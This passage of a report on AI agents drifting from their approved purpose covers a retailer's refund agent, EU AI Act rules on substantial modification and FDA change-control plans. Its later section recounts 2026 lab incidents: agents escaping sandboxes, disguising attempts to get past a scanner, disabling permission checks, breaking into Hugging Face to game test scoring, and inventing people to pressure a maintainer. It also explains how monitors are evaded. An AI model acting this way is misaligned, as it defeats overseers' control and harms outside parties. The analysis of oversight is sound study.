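In week 5, the monitor raises its alarm because the average refund has reached £11.59, against a baseline of £10. If the agent issues 1,000 refunds a week, it is paying out £1,590 more than expected each week. Nobody recalls approving a change to version 1 of the purpose. The head of customer service opens a review and records the date, the figures and the version in force. A colleague from finance then compares last week's refunds with a sample from before the rise.

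| | Fault | Accepted but unapproved use | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the review finds | A summary omitted a rule, so the agent refunds whole orders when one item is broken | Staff have the agent add a £5 delivery charge to about a third of refunds | An invented manager's code persuaded the agent to pay £45 to about 45 new accounts |
| What the retailer records | The cause, the repair and who checked it | When the habit began, who asked to make it official, and the decision with reasons | The conversations, accounts and payments, kept away from possible suspects |
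| What happens to the purpose | Version 1 stays | Version 2 if the approvers agree, otherwise version 1 stays | Version 2 adds a temporary £10 limit for new accounts |
| What else changes | The rule moves to the agent's standing instructions, and the case joins the tests | A trial if they agree, otherwise a block on adding delivery charges | The retailer blocks the accounts, and the trick joins the tests |
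| What happens to the baseline | Stays at £10 | Moves to £12 after full approval, otherwise stays at £10 | Excludes the fraudulent refunds |

The explanation has to account for the whole rise. If delivery charges come to only £900 of the £1,590, the other £690 still needs explaining. Otherwise a harmless habit could hide a fraud, and the new £12 baseline would include the stolen money.

If the approvers accept the staff habit, version 2 should start on the day they sign it. The earlier payments stay on record as unapproved, but that is no reason to punish anyone. According to Herrmann, people make a technology their own partly by using it in ways that neither its designers nor the organisation's rule-makers intended. Staff who expect punishment will hide such uses, and the retailer will be unable to assess them.

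In the fraud case, the retailer can impose the £10 limit immediately because it narrows the agent's purpose. Removing the limit widens the purpose again, so it needs both signatures. The retailer might set a date for deciding whether to remove the limit, since otherwise an emergency measure could restrict honest new customers for years.

### Managers who ratify whatever already happens

If the approvers approve every new habit in how staff use the agent a month after it starts, the retailer's records will show a series of approved changes, but staff behaviour will have determined all of them. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of complaints closed has a similar reason to accept a new use of the agent.

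The retailer can record when each use began and when somebody approved it. If most uses began before approval, the procedure is following practice. The retailer could also occasionally submit a proposal that the approvers ought to reject, such as refunding customers without checking that an order exists. As with permission prompts, planted errors like this are a better test than the approval rate.

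De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues admit that an institution can adopt all of ARIA's documents without adopting their substance. They suggest independent assessment, and for their field studies they want outside academics with the right to publish whatever they find, because a company that evaluates its own governance has an incentive to conclude that it works.

### Small approvals that add up to a new purpose

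Small changes to an agent's purpose can add up, just as they can in a monitor's baseline. If the approvers raise the £50 refund limit by 20% every quarter, it goes to £60, £72, £86.40 and then £103.68. The limit more than doubles in a year, even though no one approved an increase of more than 20%. Each proposal should therefore show the change from the original purpose as well as from the last version. The retailer could also require a full review once the limit is more than 50% above the original, which would happen at the third increase.

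One of the ARIA simulations shows how checks on individual programs can miss a problem in the whole system. In the simulation, 200 credit-scoring programs assessed two groups of equally creditworthy applicants, one of which had sparse credit records. The programs deducted points for uncertainty, so applicants with sparse records scored lower. Every program passed its own check because it treated applicants with the same score alike, yet the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. When the simulation also monitored the gap and restricted the programs, the gap stayed at about 5 points. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues designed the simulation to produce this effect and gave the monitor perfect information about the gap, so it doesn't show how large the problem is in real banks. Approving changes to an agent's purpose one at a time has the same weakness,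 because each change can be small enough to pass while nobody checks how much they add up to.

A fixed ceiling prevents some of this. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, the person a trading agent acts for sets a ceiling of $30,000 per order, and the company's policy at first allows $10,000. New evidence can change how much the agent may do, but cannot raise it above the ceiling.

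Ceilings can limit amounts, but they do not prevent new kinds of work. The refund agent could begin to record which customers claim often, and later refuse some of them, without any sum of money increasing. For such changes, the retailer could ask whether it would approve the agent's current purpose if someone proposed it today for a new agent. Someone who approved none of the earlier steps should answer. The original purpose may have been too cautious, so a large departure from it justifies a full review but not necessarily a return to version 1.

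### Reviewers who lose the skill to judge

All these reviews depend on people who can still tell a good refund from a bad one. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues argue that a credit analyst who hasn't made a credit decision for years cannot meaningfully review a credit agent. They base this on older research on automation and have not measured it in people who oversee agents. ARIA would assess reviewers' judgement before automation begins, periodically give them realistic cases to decide, and require a minimum amount of practice. The proposed field studies would compare the quality of these reviewers' oversight with that at other organisations after 6, 12 and 24 months.

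If the retailer keeps refund cases from before the agent arrived, each reviewer could decide 20 of them afresh every month, which would take two hours at six minutes a case. A reviewer whose decisions have become much more lenient than the original ones would discuss the differences with a colleague before approving further changes.

However, old claims only let reviewers practise old skills, since claims from before the agent was introduced may contain no AI-generated photographs of damage or conversations in which a customer manipulates a chatbot. The retailer would have to add recent frauds to the exercise. It would also have to include some unusual claims that turned out to be honest, or its reviewers might learn to distrust everything unfamiliar.

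## What do law and official guidance require when an agent's use changes?

Changing an agent's use can create legal duties that a company's managers cannot waive, even if they have the authority to approve the change. The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation whose requirements become stricter as the risk of an AI system rises. Duties under the Act depend mainly on whether a system still matches what its maker described and assessed, rather than on internal approval. A change that managers properly approved may therefore make the company legally responsible for the whole system, and a change the company would call drift may have no consequence under the Act.

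### Whose purpose counts

Under the Act, an organisation is a "provider" if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. It is a "deployer" if it uses a system under its own authority. The retailer is only a deployer if it buys its refund agent from a vendor, but it is also the provider if it builds the agent itself.

The Act also has its own definition of "intended purpose". In the European Commission's official online copy of *Article 3*, it means the use that the provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the vendor's manual says that the agent can issue refunds and goodwill credits, but the retailer forbids credits, an agent that issues a credit has drifted from the retailer's purpose but is still within the provider's.

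A "substantial modification" is a change to a system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

Only high-risk systems need this assessment. They include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places customer-service agents outside the high-risk group unless they feed into decisions about credit or insurance. The retailer could therefore add goodwill credits to its refund agent's tasks, or fail to notice that staff had done so, without making a substantial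 modification. Other law, such as data protection, would still apply.

It can be hard to tell whether a change to a high-risk system is an ordinary update or a substantial modification. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) imagines a company that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and has it analyse videos of candidates. If the vendor's assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are probably a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether HR would be making a substantial modification if it only lowered the shortlist cut-off through a settings page the vendor supplied.

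The vendor can reduce the number of changes that later count as unforeseen by covering more of them in its first assessment. Schnurr describes this as a strategic choice, because it determines who has to pay for reassessment. A very broad assessment has the same weakness as a vague purpose, but an assessor can at least ask the vendor to show that it tested everything it claims to cover.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

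Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must still give the new provider technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. It owes none of this help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

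A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. According to Nannini and colleagues, oversight must work while the system is in use and suit its level of autonomy. The system must keep logs that let people trace what happened. After release, the provider must collect and review experience from the system's use to identify when something needs correcting. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and monitor how the system works.

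None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The "Digital Omnibus", or *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for systems in the eight listed areas, including employment |
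| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for systems that are high-risk because of product-safety law |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Except for systems meant for public authorities, high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. The Omnibus also introduced fines for original providers that fail to cooperate with new ones.

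### An office agent that begins to screen applicants

Suppose the retailer has a warehouse in Ireland, where the Act applies, and licenses a general office agent for its staff there. The agent summarises documents, drafts emails and arranges meetings. In January 2028, managers with 200 applications for ten jobs start using it for hiring, and by May it is deciding who gets an interview. No one has approved this use or changed the software.

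| What the managers ask the agent to do | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Summarise each CV | Unclear. The Act has an exemption for systems that do only preparatory work, though it does not cover systems that profile people |
| Compare applicants' skills and experience in a table | Unclear. The managers still choose, but the table may determine whom they consider |
| Rank all 200 and email rejections to the lowest 150 | High-risk, because filtering and evaluating applicants is one of the listed uses |

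Schnurr discusses a similar case, in which HR staff use a general assistant to summarise and compare CVs but rank the candidates themselves. He finds it unclear whether this use is close enough to recruitment to make the company a provider. He warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of general-purpose AI into providers of high-risk systems.

In practice, the retailer has to notice the change on its own. Schnurr finds no direct duty in the Act for a company to tell the original provider when it modifies a system, and a vendor with thousands of customers can see little of what each one does. The managers who made the request may not know the law, and the legal department doesn't know what they asked for. A monitor that counts actions won't help much, because summarising documents is the agent's normal work. The retailer would do better to write "no evaluation of job applicants"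 into the agent's intent profile and have any request involving CVs trigger a review.

If the retailer has become the provider, it must either stop the screening or meet the requirements for a high-risk system. To meet them, it must assess and document the agent, register it in an EU database and monitor it. The retailer would carry out the assessment itself, because biometric systems are currently the only listed use that requires an outside assessor. It would need technical information that only the vendor has, but Article 25 would give it no right to the vendor's help if the vendor had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Buying a system made for recruitment would probably be cheaper.

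However, the retailer might not be the provider, depending on how the vendor marketed the agent. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's purpose includes high-risk uses if the vendor presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. On this view, an agent sold for "any office task" may have been high-risk from the start. The vendor would then be the provider, and the retailer would have only a deployer's duties, even though its managers did the same thing.

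The draft guidelines are not binding, and the Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 when it published them. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that the consultation closed in July 2026 and that business groups complained the draft could classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI.

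It is also uncertain whether managers can change a provider's purpose just by using a system differently. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use that departs from the provider's purpose but results from predictable human behaviour. Ranking applicants with the agent looks like a new purpose if a written hiring procedure requires it, but more like misuse if a few managers do it quietly. If courts adopted that distinction, a company that formally approved the screening could face heavier duties than one that ignored it, which would be a poor incentive. Applicants face the same risk in both cases, so I expect regulators to resist that reading.

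If the managers had begun ranking applicants in 2026, the retailer might claim the exemption for older systems. That exemption ends when a system's design changes significantly, but its wording includes nothing about a change in use. Even if exempt, the retailer would have to obey data protection and discrimination law, which already apply to hiring.

Finally, an agent might start screening without anyone asking it to. If a manager told it to "fill the Saturday shifts", it could find the folder of applications, rank the applicants and invite five of them. Schnurr thinks the rule on changed purposes fits such cases badly, because it assumes that somebody decided to put the system to a new use.

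### Can drift itself be a substantial modification?

Nannini and colleagues argue that a change in an agent's behaviour while it runs can count as a substantial modification in law. They distinguish three kinds of change. If the agent picks tools from a documented list or uses information from the current conversation, and the provider tested this in advance, there is no legal modification. If the agent retrains itself on new data in a way the provider did not assess, this may be a substantial modification. The hardest case is unplanned drift, as when an agent combines its tools to do new kinds of work or builds up memories that gradually alter its decisions.

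Nannini and colleagues mainly argue that nobody can establish whether a substantial modification has occurred unless the provider keeps numbered snapshots of the agent's run-time state, which includes its tools, its memory and the rules it is under. Suppose a provider's recruitment agent rejected 30% of applicants over 50 in January and 38% in June. The applicants may have been different, the gap may be chance, or the agent may have changed. To find out, the provider could run January's applications through June's agent, but only if it had saved a snapshot in each month. Without the snapshots, it could not tell drift from normal variation.

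They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift cannot be traced doesn't meet the Act's requirements and cannot lawfully go on the EU market. They presented this as current law in April 2026, but since the Omnibus it is better read as a claim about what will apply from December 2027. They also overstate one source by citing Rath's simulations as an empirical demonstration that drift is measurable.

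Part of the difficulty is that the idea of a substantial modification comes from EU product-safety rules. The Commission's guide to those rules, the Blue Guide, applies a three-part test to software. An update creates a new product if it changes the product's functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not anticipate, if it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and if somebody then supplies the product or puts it into service. This test works for an update released on a particular date, but an agent that changes a little every day has no single moment at which to apply it. Gardhouse and colleagues make a related criticism, arguing that the whole Act assumes that systems have clear limits when companies deploy them and that their risks stay fairly stable.

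A narrower reading fits the Act's wording better. A substantial modification is a change to an AI system, and an agent with the same model, tools and instructions has not obviously changed just because it behaves differently. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for adaptation after deployment, and Article 43(4) does not count changes to a learning system as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The Act also addresses drift by requiring a provider that finds its agent behaving badly to correct it, whether or not the cause counts as a modification.

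Schnurr supports a narrow reading because providers might put off improvements if routine updates could trigger a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that reading, gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared, though he alone is responsible for the paper's conclusions. He also acknowledges that many small updates could add up to a different system, and suggests that regulators consider a periodic check on their combined effect.

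The narrow reading seems right for an agent whose behaviour varies while its components stay the same. It is less convincing when the agent's memory changes. If a recruitment agent has stored hundreds of notes saying that managers prefer people who live nearby, it is applying a criterion that the provider never assessed, and the notes are part of the system. Nannini and colleagues are also right about record-keeping on either reading, because a provider has to detect drift before it can correct it. But snapshots can show only that the agent changed, not whether the provider foresaw the change in its assessment.

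### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

US medical-device law lets manufacturers and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) settle some of these questions before a change happens. A manufacturer normally needs new FDA clearance or approval for a significant change to a device. Since 2022, a statute has allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

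The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that they have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the maker expects to make. The second is a protocol for each change, covering the data, any retraining, the tests the new version has to pass, and how users will learn about the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

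A hypothetical device that looks for bleeding in brain scans might have a plan that allows its maker to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The protocol could require testing on 2,000 scans not used in training, and specify that the new version must detect at least 95% of bleeds and wrongly flag no more than 10% of healthy patients. If the new version detects only 93%, the maker must keep the old one. Using the device to look for tumours would be outside the plan, because planned changes should keep the device within its intended use. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan can't rely on that plan to avoid a new application.

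An agent with one job could have a similar plan. The retailer could approve in advance a replacement of the refund agent's language model, provided that the new model decides at least 480 of 500 old cases correctly and pays none of 50 planted fraudulent claims. If a monitor reports a change in behaviour after the replacement, the retailer will already have a dated approval and a test result to point to.

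The approach suits general-purpose agents much less well. A tool that looks for bleeding on scans can be checked against a clear answer, but no single test covers an office agent that writes emails, books travel and summarises contracts. Its maker also can't list the changes in advance, because many come from users finding new jobs for it. A plan of this kind doesn't cover new purposes, so it wouldn't have stopped the managers who began using their agent to screen applicants, though it would have made clear that the new use needed a separate decision.

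A plan for changing one system can also miss effects on others. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital has one AI system that scores patients' risk before surgery and another that uses those scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's maker improves it under a plan declared in advance. The second system, though unchanged, may then work worse because its maker tested it with the old scores. Agents that pass work to one another have the same problem.

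### Guidance from Singapore and FINRA

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework specifically for AI agents. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before deployment, and decide which actions need a person's approval, especially those that are hard to reverse. It also advises them to test agents, introduce them gradually, keep monitoring them and train the people who use them. It warns that people may trust an agent too readily after it has worked well for a while. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

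FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms under government supervision, warns in its 2026 annual oversight report that an AI agent may act beyond what its user intended or had the authority to allow. It suggests that firms consider monitoring agents' access to systems, tracking their actions and decisions, restricting what they can do, and deciding where a person should be involved. The report creates no new duties, but firms are still bound by FINRA's existing rules, including the rule that each firm must have a system of supervision reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law.

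The two documents give similar advice, and neither has a legal threshold like the EU's substantial modification, but the laws behind them differ. Suppose staff at an American brokerage begin to use an office agent to send clients personal investment recommendations. The rules on recommendations and supervision apply from the first one, however the vendor described the agent and whether or not a manager approved the new use. Nobody has to decide whether the agent's purpose has changed, which avoids much of the uncertainty in the Irish warehouse example. But this works only where detailed rules for the activity already exist, and the firm still has to discover what its staff are doing.

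## What happened when AI laboratories adjusted the oversight of their own agents?

In 2026, several AI laboratories discovered agents working far outside their tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each published an account of what went wrong and what they changed. In most cases the agents were taking part in tests, without some of the safeguards that customers' agents have. The cases are therefore better evidence of how organisations respond to drift than of how often an ordinary company's agent would drift.

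### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that the company trained to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of it under monitoring.

One of the model's tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions are to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox should have prevented this, and earlier models had given up at the same barrier, but this model spent an hour looking for a way out, found one, and published its results.

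This was drift, because the contest's organisers had no authority to override OpenAI's instruction. The agent spent an hour getting past a barrier, which is harder to attribute to confusion than mixing up two sets of instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. OpenAI's agent had published only a training method, but it could have published confidential data the same way.

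In another case, the model noticed that other systems had already solved its problem in private submissions, and it tried to get those submissions. A scanner blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised the next one. It told the user in its comments that it was getting around the scanner, but this disclosure helps only if somebody reads the comments while the agent is still working. According to OpenAI, each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the result.

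### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

OpenAI paused access to the model. It credits limited, monitored use with revealing the problems, but doesn't say whether a monitor or an employee noticed them first, or how long the pause lasted. During the pause it turned the failures into new tests and gave users a better view of what the model was doing in long sessions. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well as a run got longer, and trained this one to remember them better. (Ying and colleagues' simulations, in which agents overstepped limits that had dropped out of view, suggest why this would matter.)

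The main change was a monitor that reads the whole run so far and looks for signs that the model is getting round a user's limit or a safety boundary. For example, if the payment system refuses to refund a broken £90 lamp, a retailer's agent might record two damaged items and refund £45 for each. Both refunds would pass a check of single actions, but a monitor that reads the sequence can detect that the agent has paid a refused claim in two parts.

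When OpenAI's monitor finds something suspicious, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. This is sensible when the user set the limit, since she knows whether she meant "only to Slack" strictly. It works less well when the limit protects somebody else, as with the other contestants' private submissions. It also works badly when the user wants the forbidden result. For example, a support worker whose agent is paused before issuing an unapproved credit will probably tell it to continue.

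OpenAI gives no detection rate for the new system. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the safeguards on, and reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But OpenAI had used failures like these to improve the model and its safeguards, so the replay mainly tests whether it had fixed known problems. The model also didn't always misbehave again in the replays, as OpenAI acknowledges.

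OpenAI also doesn't give a false-alarm rate. It says the first version of the monitor was deliberately conservative and that it has since tuned the system to interrupt users less, without weakening the safeguards. Without figures, an outsider can't tell whether the monitor improved or OpenAI only raised the threshold for an alarm.

OpenAI describes three of the low-severity misses:

- The model started another coding agent with its permission checks off, although it had no need to turn them off.
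- It noticed that a machine had disappeared, and without good reason logged into others belonging to its user. It also tried, unsuccessfully, to get into colleagues' machines.
- It issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on a machine, but the command timed out.

"Low severity" seems too mild a rating for the last two incidents. They did little damage partly because the logins failed and the command timed out, neither of which shows whether the model was keeping to its purpose. A company that grades incidents by their outcome will underestimate how often its agents try to exceed their authority.

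OpenAI restored limited access after the replay. Several weeks later, on 20 July, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in its internal use of this model. That same day, OpenAI realised that agents in one of its research environments had probably broken into another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to write a working attack on software with a known flaw. They should have stayed in an isolated environment. OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

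The best independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents got into the company's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

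Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. OpenAI thinks the agents were looking for the answers. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring program. METR also found agents that recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined in anyway, which is drift whether or not an agent can be malicious.

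### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages and probing the internal network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

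On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down a shared software service. Responders investigated the next day and found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI shut the service down, closed the gaps it had found, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July. OpenAI explains that its incident response leaders had not understood the significance of the messages between agents.

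Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI's staff did not find evidence that the intruders were OpenAI's own agents until after another internal alarm on 19 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The response to the 27 June alarm is the hardest to excuse, because the monitoring had worked. Staff traced the alarm to the right run and saw that the agents were doing something nobody had planned, but they let the run continue. One plausible reason is that the test asked agents to attack software, so probing a network may have looked like part of the task.

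### Making staff justify carrying on

Under OpenAI's new rules, when its monitors identify a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This seems to reverse the approach in June, when staff apparently wanted a reason before stopping a run. OpenAI is also specifying who may pause a run, isolate a system, or approve a restart.

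OpenAI also monitors more of its work than it used to. The company explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring concentrated on internal use and some training runs, which it had considered the riskiest. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts practice tasks and earns a reward for success. On 7 August, OpenAI extended the requirement to all tool use by its next model, Astra, because it had concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

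These changes delayed a lot of work. OpenAI shut down the research model that had driven the attack, and paused other research runs that could execute code or reach the internet until it had checked them. It suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays" but gives no monetary figure.

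OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may well be true, but OpenAI made the claim after it had studied the attack and improved its monitors. An alert alone would not have been enough, since the June alarm also reached the right people. The 30-minute rule is at least as important as the better monitor. OpenAI doesn't say how often false alarms now stop legitimate research.

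METR's investigation can't establish whether the new oversight works. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and OpenAI's planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where its report notes otherwise. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for investigations that also examine whether a developer's remedies address the causes of an incident.

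### Anthropic's halted tests and training

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar problems in its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were doing a cyber exercise in an environment run by an outside company. They had been told that the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but somebody had left it connected by mistake. In one case, the invented target had the same name as a real website.

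It is less clear than in the Hugging Face case that these agents knowingly left their purpose. Anthropic's preliminary diagnosis in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is that the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic accepts that the confusing set-up contributed.

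It now asks its outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves a connection open, the description is false and gives the agent no rule to follow, but the instruction still applies. The same advice would improve an intent profile. If the only line about discounts in the retailer's profile is that the refund agent "has no access to discounts", the agent will have no rule to follow when an update to the shop's software gives it that access.

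Anthropic suspended external cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly suspended internal tests too. It also stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. During the pause it built a monitor that blocks attempts to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It had to modify the monitor for training, because a model that gets less reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid being caught. By 31 August the cyber tests and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk training tasks were still paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

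Some of Anthropic's changes came before these incidents. In February, it discarded three days of training after a model began to game its rewards, for example by addressing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was creating tasks faster than it could check them. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks then in use, and returned those to use only after repairing them. In a separate security effort that began the same month, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

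To test whether flawed training tasks matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, behaving worse than any of the publicly available models Anthropic compared it with. This supports the decision to repair the tasks, although training on 80 flawed tasks in a row is an extreme case.

The spring changes left a large gap in the oversight of tests, especially those run by other companies. For most of these, Anthropic only reviewed a sample of records afterwards. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. In a later assessment of the July incidents, Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

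### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI had its own incident in the same month. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models try to solve a security challenge on them, in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, and when somebody challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world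 harm.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. But these percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI had also set up the task wrongly in some runs, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going beyond the task. Other agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

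The agents had no explicit instruction to avoid deceiving real people. AISI had thought the instruction unnecessary because the models' training should already discourage such deception. The agents were therefore permitted to do much more than their purpose covered, and the testers had left part of that purpose unstated.

AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within about an hour, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also stopped related tests and disabled internal access to the most capable models, without saying for how long. It has since begun tightening its network controls and adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. Testers will have to justify internet access each time rather than grant it by default.

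Nobody had broken a rule, but AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The retailer could make the same mistake if it replaced its agent's language model but kept every limit it had set for the old one.

### The September pause and the restart

In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company announced this hours after disclosing several incidents from the summer. Agents gathering information from US government websites had done more than anyone asked. Some found developers' access keys for Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. Others posted public information from the Securities and Exchange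 Commission elsewhere online without authority, as agents had done with the NanoGPT results.

These tasks seem much closer to ordinary office research than a cyber test is, so they may be more relevant to other companies. The harm was also smaller. The commission confirmed that agents had not accessed any non-public information, and the Department of Education found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. Transluce, an AI evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

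The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the immediate reason for the pause was a different incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training restarted on 1 October after 11 days, so the pause must have begun around 20 September, several days before the announcement. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's internet access to 2 September, which may be a misprint for 20 September.

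OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. It described those safeguards in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, more than three weeks after the restart. Training now takes place without internet access. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the new environments. The agents broke out in several ways and reached the live internet, and OpenAI says it then fixed the weaknesses they had used. It found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but harder routes may exist.

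The day before, METR and Redwood Research had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this.

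The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of this activity may have been trivial, but with so many organisations notified, the published cases are probably only a small part of what happened.

### Did oversight adapt, or only react?

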